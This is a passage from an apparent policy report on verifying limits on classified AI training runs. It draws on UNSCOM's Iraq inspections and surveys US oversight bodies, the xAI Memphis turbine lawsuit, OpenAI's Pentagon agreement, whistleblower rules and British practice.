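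The empty palaces were weak evidence about whether Iraq was hiding weapons, because a government hiding weapons and an innocent one expecting bombs both had good reasons to move everything out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first would clear its palaces 95 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent of the time. An inspector who began with a 50 per cent suspicion would raise it to only 54 per cent after finding the palaces empty. Any plausible pair of numbers would give a similar result.

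Iraq accused the inspectors of spying, and the accusation was partly true. From 1996 UNSCOM used radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi units it believed were moving hidden weapons and documents. The same units protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could also help someone find and kill him. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's equipment and staff as cover for its own spying, and American officials confirmed parts of the story. By then Iraq had ended its cooperation, and UNSCOM never returned after the United States and Britain bombed the country in December 1998. The targets included the headquarters of the security services that the inspectors had been studying.

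In December 1999 the Security Council created a new inspectorate, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. It accepted intelligence from governments but did not share its findings with them. An inspectorate for classified data centres would need similar rules from the beginning, because the information Iraq wanted to protect could not be made secret again after it leaked.

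In November 2002 the Council gave the new inspectors unrestricted access to the presidential sites, overriding the 1998 memorandum. They entered a Baghdad palace without warning that December. They made more than 700 inspections before the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with no host government to obstruct it. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, leaving only scattered munitions from before that year, and it found no evidence of a biological weapons programme after 1996. Iraq had therefore not been using the presidential sites to hide the arsenal that many governments suspected. Saddam's government had other reasons to keep inspectors out, including his personal safety and a wish to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq still had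 such weapons.

Earlier Iraqi obstruction did conceal violations. Iraq denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Inspectors disproved this largely by tracing imports, which showed that Iraq had bought far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use. Iraq also long denied having a project to put the nerve agent VX into weapons, and the Arms Control Association credits laboratory analysis of samples with exposing it. An American laboratory reported that result in June 1998, four months before Congress forbade inspectors to send samples collected in the United States abroad. French and Swiss laboratories that tested other samples got less clear results.

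The inspections disarmed Iraq more thoroughly than almost anyone outside the country believed. The restricted sites mattered mainly because they left a doubt that Iraq could not remove later, when it wanted to. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not prove they were gone. A government that secretly deleted a forbidden model would have the same problem.

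The parties to a training limit should therefore not treat a refusal as proof of a hidden run. They could make the refusal itself a violation with a fixed penalty, such as a lower ceiling on the host's exempt chips, so nobody would have to guess what was inside. Chip accounts would also make an empty building more informative than the Iraqi palaces were. Nobody had a list of what those palaces had contained, but a host that had declared 5,000 chips in a hall would have to show inspectors where the chips had gone.

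## Domestic oversight of classified AI training

In the United States, the operators of a classified facility and their managers would know about a large training run there, and several outside bodies have a legal right to ask about it. But most of those bodies check whether officials have followed the rules, and no American law limits how large a model an agency may train, so an investigator who discovered a run of 10^26 FLOP might have no violation to report. Only the agency's superiors, up to the president, and Congress, through its control of funding, could stop a run just because they thought it unwise.

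### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes secret government work even harder to oversee. In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), an interview about the book of that name, she describes one black box inside another. The outer box is classification, which hides agencies' work from the public and many officials. The inner box is the model, because its designers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

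Government secrecy and the opacity of AI models each make the other harder to oversee. When a secret programme relies on human judgement, a committee can summon the official responsible and question them. Outside researchers can test an opaque model if it is public. But if the model is also secret, the researchers have no access to it, and the official may not know the answers to the committee's questions. Deeks judges the damage by whether the government acts lawfully and competently, gives reasons and answers for its mistakes, which are standards that people of any party could share.

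The opacity of AI models matters less for a compute limit than for most rules about AI, because an overseer can add up chip-hours without understanding the model. It becomes a problem again if the overseer must decide whether a model below the limit is dangerous.

### Testers and lawyers inside the agencies

President Trump replaced the rules for military and intelligence AI in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, with a classified annex due within 90. The published text also allows agencies to develop their own AI and calls for new high-security computing sites, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a training run or record its compute. Testers may therefore not see a model until training is over.

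The earlier memorandum, from October 2024, required agencies to list their "high impact" AI systems every year. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, hoped that agencies would publish summaries of those lists. Trump's memorandum rescinded that requirement along with the rest of the earlier memorandum. Patel also notes that agencies' chief AI officers must both promote AI and check it, so the person best placed to question a large training run may also have proposed it.

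Agency lawyers can see a programme's legal basis and the sources of its data if the agency consults them. Deeks wants them involved before engineers start building, but suspects that agencies often consult them only after buying a system, leaving them to deal with the problems. When a contractor trained the model, the lawyers may struggle to trace the data.

A compute cap would give lawyers a definite number to apply, but they could still disagree about how to apply it. Deeks describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, in three groups with different instructions, wrote software to enforce a speed limit. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, partly because the programmers disagreed about when repeated speeding was one offence or two. Agency lawyers would have the same trouble deciding whether a training run that stopped at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and resumed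 a month later was one run or two.

### Inspectors general

Most large American agencies have an inspector general, whose office has auditors, investigators and a right to the agency's records. A complaint, a request from Congress or the inspector's own audit plan can start an inquiry. Cleared auditors could read a cluster's logs, so they could probably establish what the chips had done better than anyone else outside the programme.

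The defence secretary and the heads of the main intelligence agencies can halt an inspector general's inquiry on national-security grounds, but must explain why to Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

Audits may come too late to stop a training run. An audit usually takes months and reviews past activity, while El Capitan could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 88 days. Inspectors also look mainly for waste, fraud and lawbreaking, and authorised staff who train a large model on an authorised machine are doing none of these.

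### Congress and the rules for secret programmes

By law, the president must keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. This requirement could cover an intelligence agency's plan to train a very large model, but officials decide whether the plan is significant enough to report.

The Pentagon's most closely held work takes place in special access programmes, which admit fewer people than ordinary top-secret work. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees at least 30 days before starting one and report on it every year. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary may leave details out of the report and give them only to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee, perhaps eight of the 535 members of Congress.

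These rules apply to programmes, not to each use of a programme's computers. A new training run on a machine that Congress has already paid for might need no new programme or money, in which case it would not start the 30-day clock. The rules for covert action, which require the president to approve an operation in writing and inform Congress, don't obviously apply either. They cover attempts to influence events abroad without revealing the American role, and training a model influences nobody abroad until someone uses it.

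A committee that learned of a classified training run could question officials in a closed hearing and threaten to cut the programme's funds. Deeks considers Congress the most powerful traditional check, but finds that it lacks technical resources and is politically divided, though its members agree on wanting to stay ahead of China. That agreement gives them little reason to slow a secret project.

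It has also become harder to tell which officials to question. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office recently became the Super Intelligence Office, and its website now names only two officials, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. In November, spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven, the military's main AI platform for command and targeting. Former officials urged more openness, telling Vincent that Congress, companies and troops need to know who is accountable. With a fuller staff list, a committee would know whose testimony to request, although the list would not reveal a training run.

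### Courts

Judges can order a government to stop a training run only if someone brings a case, and few people could show that a secret run had injured them. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would expose state secrets. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, would hear about a model only if it came up in a surveillance matter. Patel doubts that the court's judges would demand the model's training data and error rates unless Congress required applicants to supply them.

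Lawsuits over a data centre's side effects face fewer of these obstacles, because neighbours can show that they breathe its exhaust. One such suit has become the clearest American test of whether security needs can protect a commercial training site from legal challenge.

### The xAI power plant

xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, powers its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis with gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the civil-rights group NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens act against polluters when regulators do not. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports the complaint's claim that xAI had installed at least 27 turbines without permits, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. Mississippi's regulator had told xAI that they needed none, because they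 sat on trailers and would stay less than a year. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. It also asked the court to halt the turbines until xAI had permits.

On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) relies on a statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Stanley called Grok's continued availability a matter of "paramount national security" and said Grok was one of only three leading models suitable for critical work on secret and top-secret networks. He also said it had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Stanley also argued that closing the plant would leave xAI less capacity to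 train future versions, making it harder for the Pentagon to keep pace with adversaries.

The Justice Department claimed that enforcing federal law belongs to the executive branch, so the government may end a citizen's suit, and that the judge may not review its reasons. It did not argue that military use exempts xAI from pollution law. In *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond calls the argument for executive control novel and thinks it could extend to other environmental laws, such as those on water and hazardous waste.

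The government appealed in September, before the judge had ruled. In October, xAI supported the government by telling the appeals court that the military was using Grok for targeting in a current conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The appeals court refused to pause the case. On 19 October the trial judge, Debra Brown, let the government join the suit but found no plausible reading of the Clean Air Act that allowed it to dismiss the suit on its own. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), written by lawyers for the NAACP, quotes the order. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that four days later the government filed a new complaint, asking for a declaration that the suit could not continue over its objection. On 30 October Brown also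 rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, ruling that the turbines were not exempt from permits as "mobile sources". At the start of November the case was continuing, and the court had not yet decided whether xAI had broken the law.

Stanley's reasoning could extend security protection well beyond classified facilities. The military uses a model, the model needs upgrades, upgrades need training, and training needs chips and electricity. By the same logic, a government could protect the cooling water or building permit of any company that supplies the Pentagon with a leading model. If judges could not review its reasons, the government would not have to prove any of these steps.

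The suit also gave the public a basis for estimating training capacity. As a rule of thumb, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, so 495 megawatts could support roughly 380,000, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. A power to end such suits would make these disclosures less likely.

The case does not show that anyone trains a classified model at Colossus 2. Stanley's statement concerns a commercial developer's ability to improve a product, and no court has tested whether military work depends on these particular turbines. The government claimed a power to end private lawsuits, not a right to keep inspectors out, and it lost in the trial court.

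### Cleared company staff

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the strongest published oversight role for a company's staff. Under the agreement, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, can use OpenAI's models only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI controls and can update. Engineers with clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says these arrangements let it check that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

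These terms let OpenAI change the filters on its own service, refuse to remove safeguards, and end the contract if the government breaks the terms. The published terms don't give individual researchers a veto, a right to inspect government clusters or a duty to report to Congress. OpenAI's staff might notice unusual traffic if an agency used the company's answers to train a separate model, but they would probably see nothing if the agency trained an open-weight model on its own machines. The agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement.

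Trump's June memorandum may weaken even that control. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or substantially change a system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. If officials applied this strictly, OpenAI might need permission to tighten a filter. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), agency heads must also end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct against administration policy.

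A company can also refuse to work with an agency, but the agency can then turn to a competitor. *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (Irion, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon dropped Anthropic's Claude after the company refused to allow unrestricted use, and made a deal with OpenAI instead. Irion expects contractual safeguards to fail against mass surveillance. Such safeguards would do even less to limit training, which OpenAI's published terms don't mention. Company staff would have far more power if the agency hired the company to carry out the training run, because they would know the run's size and control the machines.

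### Whistleblowers

Intelligence employees and contractors may report an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law, to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to Congress. A technician who complained on the first day of an 88-day training run could alert Congress by day 21. A run of 10^24 FLOP on El Capitan would have ended 20 days before that.

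The agency head can also hold up the report. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine until about three weeks after the deadline. And without a legal limit on training, an employee would struggle to show that a large training run was a violation.

Going to the press avoids these obstacles but can lead to prison. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, and Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, both exposed secret surveillance through the press. Neither was an agency employee, so company staff may matter more as witnesses than as official overseers.

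### The British contrast

Britain gives judges an earlier role. Its intelligence agencies generally need approval from a minister and an independent judicial commissioner to keep large datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them. A 2024 law relaxed the rules for data in which people have little expectation of privacy. The agencies wanted this change partly to help them train AI. A judicial commissioner may still have to approve a category of data, and inspectors can later check how an agency used it.

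A British agency that wanted to train a model on millions of travel records would therefore need approval from a judge outside the agency before it began. The judge would examine the effect on privacy but not the amount of compute used. A weapons laboratory that trained an equally large model on simulations might need no such approval.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine the agencies' spending and policies in private, but ministers can withhold sensitive information from it, and it has only limited access to current operations. It could therefore investigate a large training run afterwards more easily than it could stop one.

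### Deeks's remedies applied to training

Deeks mainly proposes a law modelled on the covert-action rules. The president would personally approve high-risk uses of national-security AI, after advice from several agencies and their lawyers, and would then inform Congress. Patel's review lists further proposals, including a joint congressional committee on AI, an expert board with access to secrets and a ban on AI in nuclear command. Deeks also hopes that allies who share military systems with the United States will ask it difficult questions.

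Patel objects that the covert-action model assumes separate, identifiable decisions, whereas battlefield AI may run all day in the background. That is a strong objection to reporting every use of AI. The covert-action model may suit training better than the uses it was meant for, because a training run has a beginning, an end and a measurable size. As proposed, though, it might not cover training at all, because Deeks thinks of high-risk AI mainly as systems that can kill people or lead to their detention.

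Congress could fix that by requiring the president's signature before any agency starts a run above, say, 10^25 FLOP, including further training of a company's model. Lawyers, inspectors and whistleblowers would then have a rule to enforce. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed going further and requiring agencies to get Congress's approval before they deploy AI in certain high-risk areas. A similar rule for training would let Congress block a run instead of just hearing about it, but agencies would resist the delay.

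The expert board is the most fragile remedy. Its likely model, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump dismissed three members. A new board would need protection against similar dismissals.

### Whether closed oversight is enough

Defenders of closed oversight argue that an agency can show a cleared committee its logs and explain its reasons without informing a rival, whereas a public report would have to leave out most of what matters. Closed access can also produce public results. In the 1970s, the Senate's Church Committee investigated secret abuses by intelligence agencies, published a long report and helped bring about new surveillance law.

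The NSA's collection of Americans' phone records is a less encouraging precedent. The surveillance court approved it repeatedly from 2006, and the intelligence committees knew about it. After Snowden exposed the programme in 2013, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it, and Congress ended it in 2015. The surveillance court and the committees had access to classified information, but the judges heard only the government's side, and committee members could not discuss the programme openly with outside experts. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that hearing from outsiders with different missions helps counter officials' biases.

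Closed oversight should therefore work better for enforcing a compute limit than for judging how dangerous a model is. A few cleared auditors can add up chip-hours, but assessing a new model may require specialists whom the committee cannot consult. Congress could reduce the problem by publishing information less sensitive than the logs, such as whether any agency had exceeded the limit that year. Patel points out that the government has already released redacted surveillance court opinions about programmes it had long kept secret.

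### Why a rival would still doubt it

A rival state would have little reason to trust even excellent American oversight. Congress and the inspectors work for the United States, and the rival cannot see their evidence. Domestic oversight could also work as intended while the United States broke its treaty, because the president could sign the required approval for a secret run and the committees could agree that it served the country.

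Allies are not neutral witnesses either, since they may benefit from the model. Likewise, few American officials would be reassured if a committee of China's National People's Congress certified that the Chinese army had trained nothing above the limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival sees a 20 per cent chance that the United States is hiding a training run. The rival expects a committee to certify compliance every time if the government is honest, and 90 per cent of the time if it is cheating, because officials would deceive or persuade the committee. A certificate would then lower the rival's suspicion only to about 18 per cent. The rival would need evidence that the American government could not control to lower its suspicion much further.
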